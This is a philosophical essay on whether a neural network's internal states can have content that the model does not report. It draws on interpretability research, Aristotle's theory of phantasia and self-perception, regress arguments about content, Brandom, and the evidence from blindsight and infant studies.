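# Whether a Neural Network's Internal States Have Content Independent of What the Model Reports

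## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through successive rounds of arithmetic. Training on examples sets its weights, the numbers that govern this arithmetic. Interpretability is the study of what happens between input and output, and researchers in the field often describe the intermediate numbers as representing something, such as a board position, a planned rhyme, or the fact that a test is under way. The network's output may not mention what these numbers are said to represent, or may contradict it. This raises the question of whether an internal state can have content (be about something, correctly or incorrectly) that the system itself does not take it to have. The question is partly empirical and partly about what it means for a state to have content.

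Suppose an engineer trains a small language model, a network that continues text, and feeds it a thousand sentences, half of them questions. The model processes each sentence in twelve rounds of arithmetic, called layers. At the sixth layer, a particular combination of the numbers is near 3 for questions and near 0 for everything else. When the engineer forces this value to 0 on a question, the model becomes less likely to continue with an answer. She then types "Do you keep track of whether a sentence is a question?" and the model replies "No." The value is about 3 just before this reply, because her message is itself a question.

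The full list of numbers that the model computes at layer six for one position in the text is an *activation*. The combination that the engineer singled out is a *feature*, a direction or pattern in activations that researchers treat as one unit and usually label with a meaning, here "question". The high value on a given sentence is a *vehicle*, the physical or numerical state that carries a content, as ink carries a sentence. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, describes a vehicle as a physical state with causal powers that produces behaviour. The state's *content*, if it has any, is what the state represents, and so what must be true for the state to be correct. Suppose that "What a day it was" also raises the value to 3. If the content is "this sentence is a question", the state is wrong about that sentence. If the content is only "this sentence opens with a question word", the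 state is right.

An *attitude* is a way of relating to a content, such as believing, doubting or wanting it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the attitude matters a great deal for AI safety, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has the war as its goal, though the content is the same. A *second-order attitude* is about one of the system's own states. Believing that a sentence is a question is first-order, and believing that one is keeping track of questions is second-order. The model's "No" is a *self-report*, meaning anything a model says about its own states or reasons through its ordinary output.

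"Feature" is the most troublesome of these words because researchers use it for both vehicles and contents, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on this point, collects examples from a well-known 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues on image classifiers. In some of the paper's sentences, weights connect features to one another, which puts features inside the network. In others, neurons recognise dog-related features such as heads, which puts features in the picture. Using one word for both obscures the difference between finding out what a model represents and finding out which part of it does the representing. The engineer has made a good start on the location (layer six, one direction) but has barely begun on the content, since her thousand sentences may not let her tell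 questions apart from sentences with question marks.

### How a language model computes

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps for the transformer, the design behind most such models. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. This vector starts off a running total, the *residual stream*, and there is one such stream for each position in the text. Every layer reads the current total and adds two more vectors to it. The attention block computes the first of these from the streams at the current and earlier positions, and so brings in information from the preceding text. The feed-forward block computes the second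 from the current position alone. Write h(ℓ) for the stream after layer ℓ, and A(ℓ) and F(ℓ) for the additions from attention and feed-forward:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + F(ℓ)

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a final matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

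The model produces a self-report by this same procedure. "No" is a token that scored well after the engineer's question. The layer-six value is computed before that score and could influence it, but nothing in the design guarantees that it does. The training text includes much of what people have written about language models, and that alone might determine the answer.

The stream can also hold information that the model's final step would not yet pick up. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, fitted a linear correction to the stream at each layer of several models. In two 32-billion-parameter models with vocabularies of roughly 100,000 tokens, the top-ranked token from the corrected stream at layer one matched the model's final token about 20% of the time. The model's own final step, applied to the uncorrected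 stream, almost never recovered the final token until near the last layer.

### Carrying information, representing, and two further steps

Many machine-learning papers would call the engineer's activation a representation before she had tested it. Ferrando and colleagues use "representations" and "activations" interchangeably. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this usage with the rise of deep learning, which LeCun and colleagues described in 2015 as a family of "representation-learning" methods. Its great advantage was that networks learned their own internal encodings of the data instead of relying on ones that engineers designed by hand. "Representation" became the name for whatever encoding a network had learned.

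Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe the broadest usage of "representation", on which any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of that data. This usage lets researchers compare encodings, for example by how much irrelevant detail each one discards, without first agreeing on what a representation really is. But on this usage a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and there is no place for error. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses who reaches to the wrong side of an object. Their visual states carry as much information about the object's location as anyone else's, so a purely informational notion gives no grounds for calling those states mistaken.

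Philosophers of cognitive science require more for representation than carrying information. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that an activation pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. The rings in a tree's trunk carry information about its age, and a forester can read them, but as Martínez (2025) observes in *Mental Representation*, nothing in the tree reads them. They therefore represent nothing to the tree. Similarly, if a researcher can recover the sentence type from an activation that no later layer uses, the activation doesn't represent the sentence type to the network.

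A system can represent something without having a state about doing so. Chalmers allows that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal, but an ordinary thermostat has no part that registers that it is representing anything. A language model is complicated enough that it might have a further state, with its own vehicle, whose content is roughly "a question state is active". This further state could be mistaken, as any state with a content could be.

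A model's report of its own state is a separate matter. Williams and colleagues recount that early studies of self-knowledge in language models measured only whether the self-reports were accurate. Philosophers objected that a model has a lot of information about systems like itself and can infer the right answer without any access to the state in question. The table sets out the main combinations for the engineer's question.

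| Carries information about questions | Represents them | Has a state about that state | Says that it keeps track | What this would look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | no | A researcher can recover the sentence type, but no later layer uses it |
| yes | yes | no | no | Later layers use the value, and nothing registers that they do |
| yes | yes | yes | no | A further state registers the question state, and the answer is still "No" |
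| yes | yes | yes | yes | That further state causes the answer "Yes" |
| yes | yes | no | yes | The model says "Yes" because its training text says that models do this |
| no | no | no | yes | The same "Yes", from a model with no question state at all |

A model could have a second-order state that never reaches its output, for quite ordinary reasons. Training might have rewarded modest answers to questions about the model's inner life, or the second-order state might affect other processing without influencing whether the model answers "yes" or "no". Either way, the transcript would be the same as if the model had no second-order state. A denial therefore leaves open whether the model in some sense takes itself to have the first-order state. A "Yes" is no easier to interpret, since three quite different mechanisms in the table produce one.

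### Three claims

People who say that a network's states have content "independent of" its reports may mean any of three things. The *separability claim* is that a state can have content that the model does not report or take it to have. The *constitution claim* is that no report or second-order attitude is part of what gives a state its content. The *evidence claim* is that one can discover a state's content without relying on the model's reports. A person could hold any one of these claims without the others, but many interpretability researchers would probably accept all three, which makes it easy to argue for one and believe one has established the rest.

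A philosopher can accept separability and reject constitution. She might think that a type of state gets its content partly from occasions on which the system correctly reports being in it. Once the type has its content, a state of that type can occur while the model reports and registers nothing, much as a word keeps its meaning when somebody mutters it absent-mindedly. She will probably reject the evidence claim too, because she thinks that finding out the content requires looking at the reports that helped create it.

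Someone else might accept constitution but reject separability. They might hold that a state gets its content from its use in the system, not from reports, but that a state with so much influence must leave the system with some attitude towards it. These views are consistent, just as every coloured object has a size but does not get its colour from its size. The same person could also doubt the evidence claim, because activations might fit too many interpretations for anyone to choose between them without the model's reports. Similarly, a doctor may be sure that a pain consists in nerve activity and still have no better way to learn what it is like than to ask the patient.

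The evidence claim can also be true on its own. Suppose that a state has its content, on each occasion, only because the system takes it to have that content. Separability and constitution are then both false. But this second-order attitude would itself have a vehicle somewhere in the activations, and researchers could look for it by measurement and intervention without asking the model anything.

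Some theories of content make the constitution claim look almost trivial. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1978 that a vehicle's content "is and must be a function of its function in the system". This formula does not mention reports. Reports could still help determine a state's content, though, if all the state did was shape what the model says about itself, because its function would then be to produce self-reports.

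The evidence claim allows researchers to use a model's output, as nearly all research on language models does in some way, provided they don't rely on it as a report. When the engineer forces the feature's value to 0 and watches the continuation change, she treats the output as an effect of what she did, much as a physiologist treats a knee jerk. She would be relying on a report if she had labeled the feature because its value rose whenever the model said it was thinking about questions.

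The claims do bear on one another in practice. To give an example of a state whose content the model fails to report, a researcher must learn that content some other way. Unless the model reports the state correctly on another occasion, the researcher has to rely on the evidence claim, at least for that state.

### Content in a part and content in the whole

The separability claim is about a *state* that has content and a *model* that fails to report it. The state belongs to a part of the system, while the report and any second-order attitude belong to the system as a whole. Harding says that her criteria concern only "subpersonal" representations, those in a system's components, and leave aside what the system itself represents at the level at which one would speak of a person. Theories of mind usually require something more before a representation belongs to the system itself. In the representational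 theory of mind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* defines it, a psychological state is a relation between an agent and an appropriate kind of mental representation, so a representation that merely occurs inside the agent is not yet one of the agent's beliefs.

Martínez gives early visual cortex as an example of a place with subpersonal representations, and most people have no opinion about what happens there. If separability requires only representations like these, it is hardly controversial for brains and would not be very surprising in networks. It would be much more surprising if a whole system believed something, in whatever sense a network can believe, but neither reported the belief nor took itself to have it. Evidence for subpersonal representations does not automatically support this stronger claim. Williams and colleagues raise this sort of doubt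 about a 2023 paper by Azaria and Mitchell, who recovered the truth or falsity of statements from a model's activations and described the project as extracting the model's "internal belief".

The engineer's exchange has the same ambiguity. She asked whether "you" keep track of questions. If "you" means the whole model, and keeping track requires more than having a direction at layer six with some influence on the continuation, then "No" may have been true, even though part of the model represented her sentence as a question at the time.

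## Aristotle on appearing, believing and perceiving that one perceives

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle described states that present the world in a way the person having them does not accept. But he did not state a general distinction between intentional content and second-order attitudes. Modern readers have reconstructed that distinction from several passages in *On the Soul* and in his short treatises on perception, sleep and dreams.

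Aristotle distinguishes how a thing appears to a creature from what the creature believes about it. He also distinguishes perceiving a thing from perceiving that one perceives it. The two distinctions are easy to confuse. A person can be fully aware of an appearance without believing it, so an example that separates appearance from belief may show nothing about awareness. References such as 428b2 give the page, column and line in the standard Greek edition.

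### Appearance and belief

The sun looks about a foot across. Someone who has learned a little astronomy believes it is larger than the whole inhabited earth, but it still looks a foot across to her. Aristotle uses this example in *On the Soul* III.3 (428b2–4) against a suggestion in Plato's *Sophist* that an appearance is a mixture of perception and belief. If the sun's looking small included a belief that it is small, she would have to hold that belief along with its opposite, but she seems to hold only the true belief.

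Aristotle's word for this kind of appearing is *phantasia*. Translators usually write "imagination", but Caston explains in *Why Aristotle Needs Imagination* that this is misleading, because much of what phantasia does happens outside consciousness and involves no picturing. Memory, expectation, desire and dreams also depend on phantasia. Aristotle says that it differs from asserting or denying anything (432a10–11). We can call up images at will, which we can't do with beliefs. A belief that something terrible is happening affects us at once, whereas an appearance of the same thing can leave us unmoved.

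Plato has a reply to the sun example. Arsenault (2025), in *Aristotle on Misperceiving*, credits the point to Barney, who notes that Plato allowed the lower parts of the soul to have beliefs of their own. The perceiving part could then believe that the sun is small while the intellect believes that it is huge. Arsenault thinks that Aristotle took himself to have excluded this a few lines earlier, with an argument about animals (428a18–24):

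1. Belief always brings conviction with it.
2. Conviction requires reason.
3. Beasts lack reason.
4. Many beasts have phantasia.
5. So phantasia is not belief.

The argument depends most on its second premise. Anyone who thinks a dog can be convinced there is a rabbit in the hedge will reject it, and Plato could answer that the beliefs of the soul's lower parts don't need reason. The argument works only for a demanding notion of belief, on which believing something means having been persuaded of it. On that notion, a creature can have states that present the world as being a certain way without having any beliefs. Plato's reply, like talk of a network's "internal belief", attributes to a part a belief that the whole may not hold.

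A more important limit for the separability claim is that the sun example separates content from endorsement but not from awareness or report. If you ask the astronomer how the sun looks, she will say it looks a foot across. She is aware of how it appears and can report it, but she doesn't believe it is that size.

### Traces that go unnoticed

*On Dreams* comes closer to describing content that a creature has but does not notice. Aristotle holds that perceiving something sets off a further movement in a creature's body, which resembles the perception and can outlast it. He identifies phantasia with this movement (428b11–429a3). By day, new perceptions keep us from noticing the faint traces of earlier ones. At night the senses are idle, and the traces appear as dreams (460b28–461a8).

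A sleeper can have a dream without accepting what it presents. Aristotle writes that the soul's ruling principle affirms what each sense presents unless something more authoritative contradicts it. For example, a small object held between two crossed fingers feels like two objects, but when we are awake we can usually correct the impression. *Aristotle on Perceptual Self-Consciousness* (Trubowitz, 2025) summarises the passage (461b29–462a8) as saying that a sleeper takes the things he dreams of to be present unless something in him contradicts the appearance. Sometimes something in him does, declaring that what appears is a dream, and the dream can continue anyway. The dream's content can therefore stay the same while the sleeper goes from accepting it to rejecting it. The rejection is itself a second-order attitude, because it is a judgement that he is dreaming.

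The daytime traces are harder to interpret. A trace of this morning's perception is still in the body at noon, unnoticed. Aristotle does not ask whether it is *about* anything at noon, or is merely a leftover movement that will be about something if it ever produces a dream. Answering that requires a theory of what gives a trace its content.

### How an appearance can be false

Caston finds such a theory in III.3. Aristotle opens the chapter by complaining that earlier thinkers had no explanation of error, although animals spend much of their lives in it. Many of these thinkers held that like is known by like. Empedocles, for example, thought that we see a fire because fiery material from it enters the eye and meets fire there. Caston points out that this doctrine explains both how a mental state arises and what it is about, since it takes the state to be about whatever caused it. If every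 state is about its own cause and matches it exactly, no state can be false.

The earlier thinkers could try to explain error by saying it occurs when unlike meets unlike. Aristotle objects that error and the knowledge of contraries would then coincide. Caston fills in the reasoning with an example from earlier in *On the Soul*, in which a carpenter recognises a curved edge by holding a straight rule against it. The carpenter knows one thing by means of its contrary, so on this proposal he would be in error while knowing it.

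Aristotle's own account of the simplest kind of perception is open to the same complaint. When we see a colour, the colour acts on the sense, the sense becomes like it, and the perception is about the colour that acted. He accepts the consequence that such perceptions are always true. Caston's proposal is that he introduces phantasia because he needs a state less tightly bound to its cause. A trace begins as a by-product of perception, rather like an echo, but what it is about depends on what it is now able to do. Let T be a trace, t a time, and S a possible stimulation of the senses:

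T is about X at time t if S would be about X and the total effect that T could have on the central sense organ at t is the effect that S would have.

Suppose you watch a salamander in the afternoon and drink half a bottle of whiskey in the evening. The whiskey alters the trace the salamander left, giving it the power to affect you that night as the sight of a huge fire-breathing dragon would, and you dream of a dragon. Dragons don't exist, so none helped produce the trace. Its content now differs from its cause, so it can be false, as Harding requires of anything that represents.

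A trace has these powers whether or not it exercises them, so Caston concludes that it has content even when it produces no experience. On this view, the noon trace has content that nobody notices. In modern terms, the trace is a vehicle, and Caston's formula for its content does not mention believing, noticing or reporting. If this is Aristotle's theory, Aristotle accepts a version of the constitution claim for phantasia. But the formula is Caston's own, built from scattered remarks, such as one in *On Dreams* that things appear to us whenever a sense undergoes the movement that an object would have caused, even if no object is causing it (460b23–25).

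Arsenault denies that Aristotle introduced phantasia to explain error, a view he finds in Scheiter and Twomey and in Caston. His main evidence, which he credits to Rapp, is the order of a passage near the end of the chapter (428b18–429a3). Aristotle first ranks perceptions by how liable they are to error. Seeing that something is white is true, or contains the least falsehood. We can be wrong about what the white thing is, and we are most likely to be wrong about features such as its motion and size. Aristotle turns to phantasia only after this ranking. An appearance that accompanies a perception seems to copy its truth or falsehood, so the error is already in the perception before phantasia is involved.

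Caston can reply that recognising objects and judging sizes already draw on memory and other abilities that depend on phantasia, so phantasia would be a source of the errors in the ranking. That is possible, but it makes the order of Aristotle's explanation odd, and Caston himself finds the rest of the passage hard to explain.

Arsenault's other argument concerns a bright red apple that looks purple from a distance. Drawing on Aristotle's account of the rainbow in the *Meteorology*, he argues that distance weakens the effect of the bright colour until it acts on the viewer as a darker colour would from close by. He thinks this explanation is better than supposing that a stray trace of purple intrudes on a weakened perception, which would not explain why distant things always look darker and never, say, yellow. Aristotle similarly explains that the shore seems to move when sailors pass it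 because the ship's motion moves their eyes much as a moving shore would. Yet Aristotle also writes at least seven times that perceptions of colour, sound and the like are true, often adding "always". Arsenault takes this to mean that anyone who sees anything is in contact with some actual colour, even if it looks different from how it is.

Arsenault's account of why Aristotle introduces phantasia fits the text better. He suggests that Aristotle needed it to explain how creatures think about and act on things that are not in front of them. But he and Caston explain false appearances in much the same way, as cases where something affects the creature as a different thing would. If Arsenault is right, this can happen in perception itself, so a creature can have false content just by looking at a distant apple.

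### The argument of *On the Soul* III.2

Nothing so far settles whether a creature can perceive without any awareness of its perceiving. Aristotle discusses that awareness in *On the Soul* III.2 (425b12–25), where he takes it for granted that we perceive that we see and hear, and asks what we do it with. His argument is very compressed. With its unstated premises added, it goes like this:

1. We perceive that we see.
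2. We do this either by sight or by something else.
3. Whatever we do it by has both the sight and the colour seen as its objects.
4. So either two things have the same colour as their object, or sight has itself as an object.
5. Two things do not have the same colour as their object (unstated).
6. Besides, if something other than sight perceives the sight, then either something further perceives *that*, and so on without end, or some member of the series perceives itself.
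7. The series cannot be endless (unstated).
8. If some member has to perceive itself, we should grant this to the first one.
9. So we perceive that we see by sight.

The Greek word behind "sight" and "perception" here can mean either a sense or an act of using it. Nearly all modern translators take it to mean the sense. Caston (2002), in *Aristotle on Consciousness*, argues that this reading makes premises 3 and 5 hard to defend together. The usual defence of premise 5 is that colour belongs to sight alone, so no other sense could perceive it. But anyone who agreed with that would not accept premise 3, which says that any sense we use to perceive our seeing must also perceive the colour.

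The premises fit together much better if Aristotle means acts. Someone who is aware of seeing a blue sky is also aware of the blue sky, which gives premise 3. If the awareness were a separate act, we would perceive everything twice, and experience is not like that, which gives premise 5. Caston found only two earlier writers who read the passage this way, the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano and one of his students.

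The regress in premises 6 to 8 leaves two other possibilities open. The first is a ring of perceptions, each perceiving the next, which would be neither endless nor, apparently, self-perceiving. Premise 3 rules this out, because each perception in the ring would also perceive whatever the next one perceives, and so would eventually perceive itself. The second, more serious possibility is that the series could stop at a perception that nobody perceives. To rule this out, Aristotle must assume that a perceiver perceives *every* one of its perceptions. Modern higher-order theorists, who say that a state is conscious when a separate state is about it, reject this assumption and so avoid the regress. A similar regress appears in modern arguments about whether content depends on an attitude.

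Caston has good evidence that Aristotle held the assumption. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he writes that someone who sees perceives that he sees, and someone who walks perceives that he walks. In the *Physics* he distinguishes living things from lifeless ones partly by saying that living things are not unaware of the changes in their senses (244b7–245a2). In *On Perception* he relies on the assumption that seeing always comes with awareness of seeing when he argues against predecessors who thought that the eye is made of fire because we see a flash when we rub our eyes in the dark. He replies that if the eye were fire, it would see itself all the time, since one cannot see something without being aware of it.

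On Caston's reading, a single act of seeing therefore has two contents. It is about the blue sky and about itself as a seeing of blue sky. One act can have both contents, just as one circle can be both red and round. The act's content about itself is secondary, since Aristotle adds in the *Metaphysics* that perceiving and thinking are always of something else and of themselves only "on the side".

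### The passage in *On Sleep*

In *On Sleep* 2 (455a12–22) Aristotle appears to contradict the conclusion of III.2. He says that we see that we see by a common capacity that accompanies all the senses, not by sight. We also use this capacity to judge that sweet differs from white, which we could not do by taste or sight alone.

Some scholars think Aristotle changed his mind, though they disagree about which passage came later. Others treat III.2 as an exploratory discussion with no settled conclusion. Caston thinks Aristotle is answering different questions in the two passages. On this reading, Aristotle asks in III.2 how many acts there are, and answers that there is one. In *On Sleep* he asks which capacity explains the awareness in that act. Hearing and tasting include awareness of themselves just as seeing does, so an act of seeing has this awareness because it is a case of perceiving,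 not because it is specifically a case of seeing. This reconciles the two texts, but only if III.2 is about acts.

### Other accounts of what one perceives

Osborne reads "perceiving that we see" more modestly. As Caston reports her view, Aristotle is explaining how we can tell that we are seeing rather than, for example, hearing. She points out that in both works he discusses this next to the ability to tell the objects of different senses apart. Caston replies that premise 3 would then be pointless. We can know that we are using our eyes without knowing what is in front of them, yet Aristotle insists that whatever perceives the sight also perceives the colour.

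Kosman tries to derive our awareness of perceiving from perception itself. According to Trubowitz, he holds that for Aristotle the presence of colour in the eye is just its presence in consciousness, and that consciousness is nothing over and above its object, so being conscious of blue is already being conscious of consciousness. Later in III.2 Aristotle does say that the activity of the perceived object and the activity of perceiving are one and the same. But he adds that what it is to be one differs from what it is to be the other, and Caston thinks this blocks the inference. Someone may recognise the man at the door as a postman but not as her neighbour, although he is both. Similarly, one could perceive an event as the blue acting on one's eyes without perceiving it as one's own seeing.

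Johansen reads Aristotle as saying that we have an inner sense that perceives our mental states, much as the eyes perceive colours. The common capacity in *On Sleep* looks like a good candidate for it. Caston objects to readings of this kind in general. If the inner sense's act is separate from the seeing, the regress starts again. If its act is the same as the seeing, it should observe the seeing as directly as the eyes observe the sky, but Aristotle says that perception is of itself only on the side.

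Trubowitz objects that Caston, Kosman and Johansen all make Aristotle too much like Descartes, who redefined seeing as *seeming* to see and so placed it in the mind. Trubowitz reads "sight" in III.2 as the eye. Right after concluding that sight has itself as an object, Aristotle raises the difficulty that what sees must have a colour if we are to see it. He replies that we also tell darkness from light by sight, although we are not then seeing a colour, and that what sees is in a way coloured, because each sense organ takes on the quality of its object without the matter. This discussion of colour would be strange if his topic were awareness of mental states. Trubowitz concludes that to perceive that one sees is to perceive, with one's eyes, that an external object is apparent through them.

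A person can therefore see without perceiving that she sees, if "seeing" here means only that her eye takes on a colour. Trubowitz cites Aristotle's remark in *On Perception* that people who are thinking hard, very frightened or hearing a loud noise do not perceive what is right before their eyes (447a15–17). Caston could accept this example, because Aristotle says these people do not perceive the objects, so they are no exception to the rule that every perception comes with awareness of itself.

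Trubowitz accounts well for Aristotle's talk of coloured eyes, and Caston for the passages in which awareness seems to accompany all perceiving. But if Trubowitz is right, unnoticed seeing is a doubtful example of unnoticed content. Trubowitz compares the eye to the air, which also takes on colours and lets us see things through it. The air carries an apple's colour without representing the apple to anything, and an eye whose colour goes unnoticed may do no more than this.

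### Content without endorsement and without awareness

Aristotle firmly supports the idea that a creature can have content it does not endorse. The sun looks small to an astronomer who believes it is huge, and a sleeper who knows he is dreaming sees things he does not believe are there. On Aristotle's demanding notion of belief, non-human animals have appearances but endorse none of them.

If Caston is right about III.2, every perception includes awareness of itself, so content without any second-order element is rarer in Aristotle. The clearest exceptions lie outside active perceiving. Caston applies the rule only to mental activities, not to stored states, so a trace can have only first-order content while it goes unnoticed. This exception depends on Caston's theory of phantasia, and a reader who thinks that traces acquire content only when they produce an appearance will not accept it.

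A harder case from modern neurology is a patient known as D. F., who could use visual information to guide her movements but reported not seeing the features in question. Caston says that Aristotle must deny that this is perception, since the patient is not aware of seeing. Aristotle could still allow that the object's form has entered her body, as a seal leaves its shape in wax, and that it affects what she does. Caston adds that we have no idea how Aristotle would really have reacted. On this account, D. F. does not refute Aristotle's rule, because her state is not a perception, but the state still carries information that she uses. Harding would call it a representation if it could also be wrong. Aristotle's rule limits what counts as perceiving, and a state could have content without being a perception.

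Caston argues that Aristotle is committed to our being aware of each act of perceiving under some description, but not under every description that fits it. I may perceive that I see blue without perceiving that I perceive this. Otherwise each act would need infinitely many contents, and the regress would return within a single perception. So someone can be aware of an act of perceiving but unaware of some of its content.

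This awareness is also much less than a belief or a report. Aristotle extends it to every animal that perceives, including those he thinks have no beliefs. On this view, a dog that sees a rabbit perceives that it sees, though it will never judge or say so. Its silence is no evidence that it lacks this awareness.

The rule also doesn't make awareness the source of a perception's content. Caston takes awareness to be essential to perceiving, so a perception of blue always includes awareness. But the perception is of blue rather than green because something blue acted on the eye.

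## Whether content requires an attitude towards one's own state

On Caston's reading of Aristotle, awareness comes with every perception but is not the source of its content. On a stronger view, awareness is the source, so a state is about blue only because the creature takes it to be. This view has some appeal because a tracker can learn from a footprint that a deer has passed, but a footprint that nobody ever reads is only a dent in the mud. A state inside a brain or a network might likewise need something in the system to take it as a sign. If so, the constitution claim is false.

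### The regress

The usual objection is that taking a state to mean something is itself a state with content. Let s₀ be any state with content.

1. A state has content only because the system has an attitude about that state.
2. An attitude about a state has content itself.
3. So s₀ has its content because of an attitude s₁ about s₀, s₁ has its content because of an attitude s₂ about s₁, and so on.
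4. Each attitude in the series is a different state from all those before it.
5. No state can get its content from a series like this that never ends.
6. So no state has content.
7. But some states do have content.
8. So premise 1 is false.

One defence of premise 5 is that each attitude must receive content before it can pass any on. Similarly, if everyone in an endless queue is penniless and promises to lend ten pounds as soon as the person behind lends it to them, nobody ever gets ten pounds. This defence is better than saying that a finite brain has no room for endless attitudes, because people believe endlessly many things in the sense that they would agree if asked, such as that 4,017 is more than 4,016, that 4,018 is more than 4,017, and so on.

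This defence depends on the word "because" in premise 1. The regress does not refute someone who holds only that an attitude always *accompanies* content, without being its source. She rejects the separability claim but can accept the constitution claim.

A few philosophers would reject premise 7. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, describe "semantic eliminativists", who hold that what cognitive science calls representations do not represent anything. But an eliminativist has no reason to hold premise 1 either, since on her view there is no content for an attitude to explain.

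Premise 4 is false if a state can be about itself. Aristotle, as Caston reads him, ends his own regress about awareness this way. Suppose that one state is about the blue sky and also about itself as a state about the blue sky. This stops the regress, but the second content is accurate only if the state is already about the sky. If the state is about the sky because of the second content, the explanation is circular, as if a scrap of paper were worth ten pounds because it bore the words "this paper is worth ten pounds". A state could still be about both itself and the sky if something else made it about the sky.

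Another response is to exempt the highest attitude in the series from premise 1, but it is hard to say why it should be exempt. Its position can't be the reason, because s₀ would be the highest state if there were no s₁, and then it would need no attitude either. If the highest state is exempt because it has some special property, such as being conscious, then that property gives a state its content, and the explanation doesn't depend on attitudes.

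### Content from public practice

A ten-pound note has value because people accept it as payment, and words arguably get their meanings in a similar way. Perhaps a system's states also get their content from how a community treats the system. This changes premise 1, since the attitudes no longer have to be the system's own. But other people's attitudes have content too, and if that content comes from the attitudes of others, the regress continues within the community.

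Robert Brandom offers the most developed answer to this problem in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He starts from what he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says that a shirt is red commits herself to its being coloured, rules out its being green, and owes a reason if challenged. Her listeners keep track of what she is committed to and what she is entitled to say. The content of her claim is its place in this network of commitments. On this view, responding reliably to something is not enough for content. Iron reliably rusts in rain, but the rust is not about rain. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as any person, but it does not commit itself to anything by doing so.

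Brandom stops the regress by denying premise 2 for the most basic attitudes. He holds that people first treat someone as committed to a claim through their actions, such as challenging her or refusing to rely on her word. They need not already have the thought that she is committed. Ordinary reports such as "I think it's red" are part of the same practice, so on this view they help to give beliefs their content, and the constitution claim is false of beliefs.

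A refusal to rely on someone's word could be a response to many different things, so describing it only as behaviour doesn't determine which claim it is a response to. If we describe it as a response to the speaker's claim that the shirt is red, we seem to have assumed the content we wanted to explain. Brandom accepts that he must describe the practice in terms of what is correct and incorrect throughout, so his theory explains content through norms and does not derive either from anything simpler.

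According to Morgan and Piccinini, Wilfrid Sellars proposed that internal states get their content from roles within the thinker that mirror the roles of expressions in a language. A state could have such an inferential role without the community scorekeeping that Brandom requires. Morgan and Piccinini object that this leaves out the relation between a state and the world, but Brandom's opponents can add that relation without adding a community. Brandom's argument also concerns the kind of content that claims and beliefs have. It leaves room for states that guide behaviour and can be wrong, which is all that Harding requires of a representation.

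### Blindsight

Many people find examples more convincing than an abstract argument like the regress. The best-known example is blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. In 1974 Weiskrantz, Warrington and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who was blind in the left half of his visual field after surgeons removed part of his right visual cortex. They asked him to reach for lights in the blind area, and to guess whether a line shown there was vertical or horizontal and whether a letter was an X or an O. D.B. said he was only guessing, but he reached accurately and told the shapes apart well above chance as long as they were large enough. He was astonished to learn how well he had done.

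Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-decision Wagering Objectively Measures Awareness*, tested another patient, G.Y., without asking him to describe his experience. He made 200 judgements about his blind field and after each one placed a small or large bet on being right. About 70% of the judgements were correct, but he placed a large bet on only about half of the correct ones, so he won much less than someone who knew when he was right could have.

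Ian Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that blindsight patients do see, very poorly. Whether a person says "I saw something" depends on how strong his impression is and how strong it must be before he will say so. A cautious person with a faint impression will say "no", but if he has to choose between X and O, he will use the impression and often choose correctly. D.B. sometimes said that a shape felt "smooth" or "jagged". G.Y.'s bets could also reflect caution, since many people dislike losing money more than they like winning it.

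Azzopardi and Cowey (1997) tested a version of this idea by measuring G.Y.'s sensitivity in a way that accounts for how cautiously he answered. He was more sensitive when he had to choose between two options than when he had to say whether something was there. People with normal sight did not show the same gap when looking at faint stimuli. This is evidence that blindsight is not just weaker normal vision, though it does not show that G.Y. had no experience at all.

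The dispute matters less for content than for consciousness. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) distinguishes having an experience from having information available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. Even if D.B. had faint experiences, he could not give a normal report of what was in front of him. But his case supports separability much better than constitution. D.B. could see and describe things normally for years before the operation, so someone could say that his visual states acquired their content then and kept it afterwards.

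### Infants, and states that are not beliefs

Creatures that have *never* had attitudes about their own states would be a better test. Roskies's *Davidson on Believers* describes an experiment in which Wynn (1992) showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen and then put a second toy behind the screen. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Wynn found similar results for other small additions and subtractions. The natural explanation is that the infants had a state that represented two toys, and that this state was wrong when there was only one. It is hard to believe that they also had an attitude about that state. A sceptic might say that longer looking shows only that an unfamiliar scene holds an infant's attention, but she would still have to explain why one toy is unfamiliar after a second has been added.

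Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, uses "subdoxastic" for states that help to cause beliefs without being beliefs, and gives examples from ordinary adults. In one, Julesz showed people a pattern of random black and white dots, with a copy for each eye. When he shifted a patch of dots sideways in one copy, people saw the patch floating in front of the rest or lying behind it. Something in them measured the difference between the two eyes' images, but they could report only that some dots looked nearer. In another example, Hess showed men two photographs of a girl that were nearly identical, except that he had enlarged her pupils in one. The men found her more attractive in that photograph but couldn't say why, and most did not notice any difference between the pictures.

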